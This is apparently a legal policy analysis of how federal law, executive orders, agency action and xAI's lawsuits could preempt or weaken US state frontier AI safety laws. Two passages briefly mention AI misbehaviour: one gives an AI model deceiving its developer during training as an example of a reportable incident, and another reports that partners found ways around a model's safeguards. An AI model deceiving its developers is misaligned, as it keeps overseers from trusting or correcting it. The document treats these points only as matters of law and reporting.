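| Floor | Survives | Survives |
| Ceiling | Falls | Mostly falls |
| Ban on laws that target model development | Probably falls, at least in part | Probably survives |

Under the federal floor, a developer would report to California by day 15 and to the federal agency by day 30, and could send both reports at once. If the federal deadline were 72 hours instead, California's deadline would still be law but would rarely matter. The hospital's lawsuit would also go ahead, since the federal act would not prevent states from requiring more care.

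The ceiling would remove California's 15-day duty because 15 days is different from 30, even though developers could easily meet both deadlines. The state could rewrite its duty to match the federal one, because the Court has allowed states to keep requirements that parallel federal law and to attach their own remedies. California might then seek its own penalties for a breach of the 30-day rule. But requiring developers to send the state a second copy of the report could count as an additional requirement.

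The hospital would also have trouble under the ceiling, because the word "requirement" normally includes the duty to take reasonable care. A jury that found the developer careless for something federal law allowed would be adding to the federal rules. The hospital could still argue that the developer broke a federal rule and claim damages under a matching state duty. If Congress had instead barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on model safety, the whole lawsuit would have a much better chance, as in the boat case. The developer could still argue, as Honda did, that the lawsuit was an obstacle to federal policy.

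It is debatable whether the ban on targeting model development would cover the 15-day duty. The duty applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which makes it look like a law aimed at model development. But it starts only after something has gone wrong, and it sets no rules for how to train a model. A court might focus on the kind of incident, since a model deceiving its developer during training is much more closely tied to development than a death after someone steals a released model's weights. SB 53's severability clause covers individual applications of the law as well as whole provisions, so California could keep part of the duty.

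The federal act would probably override SB 53's duty to report incidents, since SB 53 singles out developers by how they train models. This version of the federal act contains no reporting rule, so developers would then have no duty to report incidents to anyone.

The negligence lawsuit, by contrast, is strong because negligence law does not target AI. Hospitals, drivers and software companies all owe reasonable care. In Oneok v. Learjet (2015), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs bring state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines, even though federal law occupied part of the field, because antitrust law applies to all businesses. The developer's best reply would be that the hospital's claim amounts to a rule on how to train models. That reply would be more persuasive if the hospital blamed the training than if it blamed the developer for ignoring warnings after release.

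### What the state laws provide for a federal rule

The three frontier laws contain clauses that let developers follow a federal standard. These clauses matter most if Congress has not preempted state law, or if it sets only a floor, which states may exceed. If Congress sets a ceiling, which states may not exceed, developers would not need the state's permission to follow the federal rule.

California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal laws, regulations or guidance documents in place of SB 53's reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as those rules and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to use the standard must first declare this to the office, and the office must withdraw its approval if the standard stops qualifying. The California Assembly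 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) suggested that this power could lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

Because guidance documents count, California could give legal force to federal advice that is not otherwise binding. The state could penalize a large developer that chose to follow the guidance and then ignored it.

In New York, developers who use a federal standard must send the state copies of what they file under it, according to Cooley. California has no such requirement, so its officials could stop receiving incident reports directly. Illinois requires its state agency to designate a federal standard that qualifies, while California lets its office decide whether to do so. But to qualify in Illinois, a standard must cover risk reduction and independent audits as well as incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on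 Frontier AI*.

The 30-day federal rule in the example would not qualify in any of the three states. A ten-day rule covering the same incidents could qualify in California but probably not in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that New York's deadline is 72 hours after a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. To replace all three states' incident reports, Congress would need roughly a 72-hour deadline and an audit requirement as strict as Illinois'.

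SB 53 also defers to federal policy in its definitions and its treatment of federal contracts. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of terms such as "frontier model," it must follow federal definitions that suit the act's purposes. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency bought a model under a contract that required secrecy about incidents, the developer might not have to report them to California, even if Congress had passed no law on the subject.

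### What returns when a moratorium expires

A federal moratorium would suspend SB 53 without removing it from California's code. When the moratorium ended, SB 53 would apply again without a new vote, unless state legislators had repealed it in the meantime. The act's wording supports this, because it gives way only "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." A permanent federal ceiling has no end date, so the state duty would return only if Congress changed the federal law.

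When a moratorium ended, a state law would take effect again unchanged unless legislators had amended it. SB 53 would still have its 2025 compute and revenue thresholds, however much the industry had changed. Legislators could update the act during the moratorium if it stopped states only from enforcing their laws. A moratorium would not pause a state law's sunset clause. Utah's AI Policy Act expires in July 2027, and legislators might see little point in renewing it if the state could not enforce it.

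It is less clear whether a state could later penalize a company for ignoring its law during the moratorium. Suppose a developer discovers an incident in the second year of a five-year moratorium and does not report it. In the sixth year, California might argue that Congress had only paused enforcement and that the developer had owed a report all along. The developer would reply that federal law had given it a right to be free of that duty at the time. Riggs' reading of Murphy favors the developer because it treats the moratorium as a right that belongs to companies. Congress could settle the question in advance by stating whether states may later seek penalties for that period.

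States might also need time to restart enforcement after a moratorium ended. New York funds its oversight program with fees from large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If a moratorium blocked those fees, the state would have to find other funding or rebuild the program afterward.

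## What can the president and federal agencies do without Congress?

A president cannot displace a state AI law by executive order. The president can tell federal lawyers to challenge it in court, tell agencies to use any preemption power Congress has given them, and try to withhold federal money from states that keep their laws. President Trump ordered all three in December 2025. A year later, none had displaced any part of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois.

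### What the December 2025 order asked for

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The table is based on the order's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Who must act | Task | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Done in January |
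| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | No sign of publication |
| Commerce Department | Make states on that list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11 | Postponed; some guidance on the money in September |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No agreement with a state publicly known |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Clock not started |
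| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law preempts state rules that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Draft in July; no final version known |
| White House advisers | Propose a federal law | None | Done in March |

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo of January 9, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), and the Justice Department has since challenged state AI law in court. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is unlawful for another reason. The executive order assigned staff to these challenges and made them a priority, but it did not give the department any new legal arguments.

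The missing Commerce list has delayed much of the rest. The list was more than a month late when Axios published *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) on April 24, and by early December no credible source had reported that Commerce had released it. Commerce did not answer Axios' questions. LawAI, a legal research institute, had expected the list to include Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, which the state replaced in May.

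The frontier laws could appear on the list too. Trump told Commerce to identify laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) named transparency requirements among the likely targets. Listing SB 53 would make it a candidate for a federal lawsuit and put some of California's broadband money at risk, but it would not make the law invalid.

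The legislative proposal is a four-page list of priorities. Under it, Congress would preempt some state AI laws but preserve state powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and government procurement, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The order had required exceptions for child safety, state procurement and most rules on data centers, but none specifically for catastrophic risk. Those exceptions limit only the proposal to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

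States kept passing AI laws, including the RAISE Act and SB 315. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The White House had more influence in Republican-led states, where its staff called legislators to get AI bills changed, according to Axios.

### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

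An executive order directs the president's subordinates. It binds others only when the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him. No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws, and Trump's order requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law."

Foreign policy is a partial exception. California once required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Bill Clinton meanwhile reached agreements with Germany, Austria and France to handle such claims through a voluntary commission. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's approach, although Congress had not preempted it.

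The Court read that exception narrowly in Medellín v. Texas (2008), holding that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international court's ruling just by issuing a memorandum. Garamendi supports the December order less than it supported Bush's memorandum, because the order rests on no agreement with another country. If a president negotiated an AI incident reporting agreement with China, a company would have a stronger argument against SB 53's reporting rules, because it could claim that they interfered with the agreement.

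Agencies can do more than the president alone, because a valid federal regulation preempts state law just as a statute does. But an agency needs authority from Congress to issue one. The leading case is Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986). The FCC had told states how to depreciate telephone equipment, or spread its cost over the years, when they set local phone rates. It argued that slower depreciation by states would frustrate the federal policy of encouraging competition. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local service to them. It wrote that an agency cannot preempt state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it."

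Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, so judges now decide for themselves how much power Congress gave an agency.

### The net neutrality case

The closest precedent for the December order is the FCC's attempt to stop states from adopting net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which it can regulate much like telephone service. It then banned providers from blocking or slowing traffic and from selling priority. In December 2017, under Trump, a new majority reclassified broadband as an "information service," a category the FCC has little power to regulate. The FCC dropped the bans and forbade states to adopt any rule it had repealed or decided against.

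California passed its own rules anyway. Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 822 (SB 822) on September 30, 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. Trade groups for internet providers sued a few days later. In October the state agreed not to enforce the law until the courts had ruled on the FCC's order.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided that case, Mozilla v. FCC, in October 2019. It let the FCC drop its own rules but, by 2–1, struck down the ban on state rules. The court held that an agency cannot preempt state rules where it has no power to regulate, and the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to regulate providers in this way when it reclassified broadband. The FCC had cited a federal policy of leaving the internet unregulated, but the court found no statute that let the agency impose that policy on states. The court left open whether a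 particular state law might conflict with the FCC's order.

The trade groups then argued that SB 822 was such a law. The Justice Department dropped its own suit in February 2021, after President Joe Biden took office. A federal judge refused to block SB 822 later that month, and California began enforcing it in March. In ACA Connects v. Bonta (2022), the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the judge's decision. The court reasoned that the FCC's choice not to regulate could not override California's rules because the agency had no authority to impose such rules itself. The court also found that Congress had not occupied the field.

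In 2024 the FCC, with a Democratic majority, reclassified broadband again and restored the federal rules. The Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025. Citing Loper Bright, the court interpreted the statute without deferring to the FCC and held that broadband is an information service. The internet providers won, but the ruling left California's law in force and made it harder for a future FCC to override it.

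In a similar case in 2024, the Second Circuit upheld a New York law that requires providers to offer cheap broadband to poor households, again partly because the FCC had given up the power to regulate broadband rates. The appeals courts that cover California and New York have therefore both refused to treat federal inaction as preemption. The appeals court that covers Illinois has not ruled on this question.

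The FCC's claim failed, but it still delayed enforcement of California's SB 822. The law was due to take effect in January 2019, but the state did not enforce it for almost 27 months, so it failed the third test of durability throughout that period. Even a weak federal argument can delay a state law for years if state officials agree to wait for the courts.

### Could the FCC or the FTC preempt the frontier AI laws?

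The FCC's task is the part of the December order aimed most directly at laws like SB 53, because a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" would cover the same subjects. But the Communications Act, which gives the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, does not mention AI models, and training one is not a communications service.

The FCC could try to distinguish Mozilla by pointing out that it would now be adopting a rule instead of abandoning one. That distinction would help only if Congress had given the FCC authority to write the rule. The Sixth Circuit held that the agency could not regulate even broadband like a telephone service, and broadband is much closer to the FCC's traditional work than AI is. A standard for AI developers would probably fail in court unless Congress passed a new statute.

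The FTC has a stronger legal basis because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices across most industries, including AI, but its theory of preemption is a problem. Under its draft statement, issued on July 1, a company may be acting deceptively if it steers its AI system's answers toward ideological aims without telling users. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to do this, and argued that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a law where the two conflict. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press, pointed out that the FTC was almost four months late and that Colorado had already replaced the law.

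Suppose a bank buys software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. A state law leads the developer to adjust the predictions so that applicants of different races get more similar scores. If the bank expected the most accurate predictions possible and the developer didn't disclose the adjustment, the FTC might call that deceptive. But the developer could obey both laws by telling the bank about the adjustment. The FTC's proposed policy statement targets undisclosed objectives, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026). State and federal law would therefore conflict only where a state requires a change and also prevents the company from disclosing it.

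The FTC's proposed policy statement is also a weak tool for preempting state laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement is guidance, not a rule, so it cannot preempt anything by itself. A company challenging a state law would have to persuade a judge that the FTC Act itself preempts that law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in comments on the draft that the FTC was exceeding its authority and could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not preempted.

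Even if courts accepted the theory, it would leave the frontier laws largely intact, because none of their main duties changes a model's answers to users.

### Conditions on federal money

The broadband condition concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.5 billion to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion was left over after the administration approved cheaper plans for building networks. Trump wanted states with "onerous" AI laws to lose access to this leftover, or "non-deployment", money.

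The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance in March to review comments and consult state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it assigned some of the money to another round of network building but said further guidance would not come soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). At the end of September, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their money, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The order's condition applies only to states on Commerce's list, so without the list it does not apply to any state.

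The Supreme Court has set limits on the conditions attached to federal funding. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states and relate to the purpose of the funding. They also cannot require a state to do something unconstitutional or pressure it so heavily that it has no real choice. The Court found the pressure in Dole acceptable, and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

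In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), seven Supreme Court justices held that a funding condition in the Affordable Care Act was unconstitutionally coercive. States that refused to expand Medicaid would have lost all their funding for the program, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds.

The coercion argument would not help California much. Its BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of a year's state spending. California has a better defense in the requirement that a condition relate to the purpose of the funding, since a duty to report AI incidents has little to do with running cable to rural homes. Trump's order addresses this objection by directing NTIA to explain how inconsistent state AI laws threaten broadband projects. California could also argue that the condition was unclear,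 because the 2021 statute does not mention AI and states joined the program years before Trump proposed the condition. NTIA could reply that states may still decline the leftover money.

The states' best argument is that Congress never approved the condition. Dole and NFIB concern what Congress may demand, and an agency has less freedom than Congress. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized it. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) similarly wrote to NTIA in March that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility over how to use BEAD funds. The statute lets NTIA approve additional uses of the money, but that power is a poor basis for excluding states because of unrelated laws.

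Community Networks' *Experts* reports that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the agency would also withhold BEAD funds from states that enforce net neutrality or have laws like New York's on cheap broadband. It adds that legal analysts doubt the agency can do this. If NTIA went ahead, California could lose money over the net neutrality law that the FCC failed to override.

A lesser-known part of the order could do more to weaken a frontier law. It directs agencies to consider whether they can make other grants conditional on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. Under a four-year grant, SB 53's duties would remain law, but developers could ignore them without penalty until the grant ended. Because only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, that official's cooperation might be enough. A state that refused and sued could invoke the same limits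 on funding conditions, but a state that signed willingly would have little reason to sue.

### The June 2026 order and export controls

In June 2026 the administration began to intervene in the release of frontier models. Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The Wilson Center describes the export control as a temporary limit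 on access by non-US persons, imposed after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards.

The voluntary framework does not preempt state law, because it imposes no duty that a state law could contradict. For example, a developer could comply with both by giving federal testers a model on June 1, then releasing it and publishing the report that SB 53 requires on July 1. The administration also cannot occupy the field of AI safety through voluntary arrangements, since field preemption depends on what Congress intended.

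SB 53's exception for federal contracts is more likely to cause trouble, because a testing contract could require secrecy about what the testers found. It is hard to establish whether the framework uses such contracts, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

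Export controls, which Congress authorized in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, are binding and would override a state law that required what they forbid. But the frontier laws do not require a company to release a model, so a federal order to withhold one does not conflict with them. A published safety framework might contain technical details that a company cannot legally share with foreigners, but SB 53 lets the company redact them. The state would keep receiving confidential summaries of the risks posed by models that a developer uses internally, including any that the federal government had kept off the market.

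In practice, the framework could help or hurt state laws. Developers can now argue that federal testing makes state rules unnecessary. That argument is weak while the framework is secret, because legislators cannot check what the government tests for, and California's Office of Emergency Services could hardly accept an unpublished standard in place of its own reporting rules. Federal testing also serves a different purpose from the state laws. It can reveal a dangerous capability before release, while the state laws make companies publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong afterward. Because the framework rests on an executive order, a later president could end it without Congress.

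## On what grounds have companies and the Justice Department challenged state AI laws in court?

Elon Musk's company xAI sued three states over AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026, and the Justice Department supported it in Colorado and Minnesota. xAI's main argument is that the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The lawsuits also include claims that the laws burden interstate commerce, are too vague to follow, take trade secrets without payment or treat people unequally. The Colorado and Minnesota laws are both on hold as of early October 2026, though no court has decided whether either is constitutional.

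None of the three lawsuits targets a frontier AI law. The California case matters most for those laws because it concerns a duty to publish information. An appeals court ruling in that case could make their safety framework requirements easier or harder to defend.

| | Colorado | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | xAI v. Weiser | xAI v. Ellison | xAI v. Bonta |
| Filed | April 9, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | December 29, 2025 |
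| Subject of the law | Discrimination by AI in decisions about people | Tools that make fake nude images | Summaries of training data |
| Claims | Free speech, interstate commerce, due process, equal protection | Free speech | Free speech, trade secrets, vagueness |
| Trial court | Ordered a halt to enforcement | Refused to block the law | Refused to block the law |
| Latest status | Enforcement suspended in early October | Suspended on October 2 | Appeal under way in July |

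### Colorado and Minnesota: suspended without a ruling on the merits

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, less than three months before the state's 2024 law on automated decisions was due to take effect. It made four constitutional claims, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, in the Trump administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law.

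The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, as LexisNexis (2026) explains. Colorado's law required companies to guard against discriminatory results but exempted AI tools meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that the exemption allowed discrimination in favor of some groups but not others, and that the law forced companies to take race, sex and religion into account. Colorado could answer that the exemption did not require anyone to favor a group, and that checking software for biased results is different from basing decisions on race.

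No judge has ruled on these arguments. The state agreed to halt enforcement, and legislators introduced a replacement law about a week after the Justice Department stepped in. The halt also covers the replacement and was still in effect in October, according to Mills, even though the new law dropped the duty at the center of the dispute.

The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado to replace its law, but the state's leaders had promised to revise it almost two years earlier, and the June 30 start date was already forcing them to act. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, therefore gives the lawsuit too much credit for the replacement when it counts the case as the first win for the Justice Department's AI task force. The lawsuit most clearly affected enforcement, because the state gave up the power to penalize companies before any court had found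 a problem with the law.

In Minnesota, xAI had to appeal to get a similar result. The state's law bars websites, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo does not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

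xAI argues that the ban is so broad that it also forbids lawful speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), a post on a technology blog with little sympathy for Musk, agrees that the ban reaches beyond "nudify" apps. Minnesota replies that the law is narrowly tailored to nonconsensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

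Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. On September 4 he ruled that xAI had waited too long by suing almost three months after the governor signed the law, and that it had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons.

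Minnesota could therefore enforce its law for only two months, despite almost unanimous support in the legislature. A company trying to block the New York or Illinois law before January 1 might face Judge Frank's objection about delay, because both governors signed the final texts months ago. But the Eighth Circuit's order makes it unclear how much weight that objection carries.

### California: the only detailed ruling

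California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including who owns the data, whether they contain personal information and when the developer collected them. xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued, but argued that the law required more. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. He rejected the argument that California was trying to influence the opinions that xAI's models express, because xAI had relied on a phrase about biased data from a labor group supporting the bill, not from the bill's text or any legislator. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it gives customers information for choosing between models. This made the law easier to defend, but he still thought xAI had a "distinct possibility"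 of winning on free speech, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because it was too general. The company wrote that datasets can give a developer a competitive advantage, but did not say that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If the state accepts those summaries, xAI will find it harder to argue that complying means giving away secrets.

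The judge also rejected the vagueness claim for now. xAI argued that the law did not define "dataset," but used the word easily throughout its own complaint.

The ruling does not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI could still win with better evidence, and it has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, the Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that AI companies control most of the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can loosen that control. California told the court that the law serves an important interest in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

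### Can a state make a company publish a safety framework?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How much it limits disclosure laws depends on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What the state must show | Where courts usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome | Facts about a company's products or services |
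| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Other commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | Most other compelled speech |

The first test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require the ad to disclose that they might still owe court costs. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013. On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the more lenient test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

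X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) is probably the most useful precedent for a company challenging a safety framework. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

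A developer could make the same argument about SB 53. The framework that the law requires must explain how the developer decides that a model has become capable of causing a catastrophe, and people disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause one. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. Nobody can buy those models, so Judge Bernal's point about helping customers choose doesn't apply to them.

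California's best answer is that SB 53 requires companies only to describe their own procedures in their own words. A developer does not have to say that AI is dangerous or adopt the state's view of how much risk is acceptable. Most large developers also published frameworks before any state required them to, which makes it harder to argue that the law forces them to say something they object to. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing an attack that kills more than 50 people than in helping customers compare datasets, so SB 53 could survive intermediate scrutiny even if AB 2013 did not.

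California has the better argument on most of the framework's ten topics. For example, how a company protects its model weights is a fact about its operations. The state's argument is weaker on risk thresholds, which require a developer to make a judgment about a disputed subject.

Two California climate laws offer a useful comparison because together they require companies to disclose both facts and assessments, and an AI safety framework contains both. SB 253 requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left both laws in force in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, but not SB 253, during the appeal. It gave no reasons, but its choice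 fits the idea that a duty to assess risks is easier to challenge than a duty to report figures.

A requirement to report only to the government is easier to defend in court than a requirement to inform the public directly. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in a 2025 case about Oregon's drug-pricing law, and Judge Bernal relied on it. SB 53's incident reports and confidential risk summaries go to a state office, so they should be easier to defend than the published framework.

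SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can safely be applied to what a company says when selling something, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But a court might protect a chief executive who writes in a newspaper that the company's models could never help anyone build a weapon, because that statement is part of a public debate. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

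Transformer reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The risk is greatest for SB 53, because a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York or Illinois. Developers might still have to produce frameworks in those two states unless other courts followed the ruling or the Supreme Court took up the issue. The Ninth Circuit could also decide the case on narrow grounds, such as how much detail AB 2013 requires. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

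Sokhansanj points out that xAI's theory would also threaten financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosure requirements. That gives judges a reason to be cautious about ruling broadly against AI disclosure laws.

### Commerce, vagueness, trade secrets and equal protection

In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law for burdening interstate trade. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

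Most of the justices still left room for a claim that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. But one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits, so the producers lost.

A developer could argue that SB 53 lets California set safety policy for models that a company trains in Texas and sells everywhere. The argument would be weak at present because the law treats California companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the same as those from other states. One framework can also satisfy all three frontier laws, and writing it costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument would be stronger if states began to make conflicting demands, such as audits under incompatible standards.

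Vagueness claims rest on due process, which requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer choose what to promise. A company that promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons would struggle to argue that it didn't know skipping the test would break its framework. The definition of an incident is less clear, because a developer has to decide whether a model's deception shows a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. A mistake could cost it up to $1 million in California.

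The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. According to Sokhansanj, the outcome depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected, when the information was developed, to keep it secret. This helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released as early as 2022, more than two years before the law passed.

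The claim is weaker against the frontier laws. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve." Illinois's audit requirement is somewhat more vulnerable to the claim because auditors must see unredacted documents. But showing a secret to an auditor does not make it public, and a developer would have to explain how the audit reduced the secret's value.

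Equal protection poses little threat to the frontier laws. They distinguish between companies by computing power and revenue, and do not classify people by race, sex or religion. Courts usually accept economic distinctions if the legislature could have had a rational reason for them. An obvious reason here is that the largest developers train the most capable models and can best afford to comply.

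The table estimates how exposed each duty is.

| Duty | Strongest challenge | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing risk thresholds in a framework | Compelled speech | Moderate |
| Publishing other parts of the framework | Compelled speech | Low to moderate |
| Publishing a report when a model is released | Compelled speech or trade secrets | Low to moderate |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Vagueness | Low |
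| Sending the state confidential risk summaries | Compelled speech | Low |
| Avoiding misleading statements | Free speech, outside commercial settings | Low to moderate |
| Passing an independent audit in Illinois | Trade secrets or interstate commerce | Low to moderate |
| Protecting whistleblowers | None that is specific to AI | Very low |

These are rough judgments about final rulings. The risk of a temporary halt is higher, as the Minnesota case shows.

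### What survives if a court strikes down one duty

The severability clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to keep the rest of each law in force if a court strikes down one part. Under a general Illinois statute, new acts are presumed severable unless they provide otherwise. California courts usually follow a severability clause if the remaining text makes sense, can work by itself and would have been passed by the legislature without the invalid part. In X Corp., the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the social media law could remain in force.

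If a court ruled that California could not make developers publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, it could strike that requirement and leave the rest of the framework in place. Developers would still have to explain how they protect model weights and respond to incidents, and to report those incidents to the state.

A ruling against the whole duty to publish would do more damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to write, implement and follow a framework, so they might still have to follow one that they no longer had to publish. The attorney general would then struggle to find out what a company had promised to do and whether it had done it, unless a whistleblower came forward or investigators obtained the document. In Illinois, losing the whole framework would also undermine the audit, because one of the auditor's main jobs is to check whether the developer has followed the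 framework.

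## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws, and what do its bills propose?

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules, and both attempts failed. In 2026 members of both parties began writing bills that would replace the state laws with federal duties, but none has become law. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so from January 2027 Congress is much less likely to pass a bill that removes state laws without replacing them.

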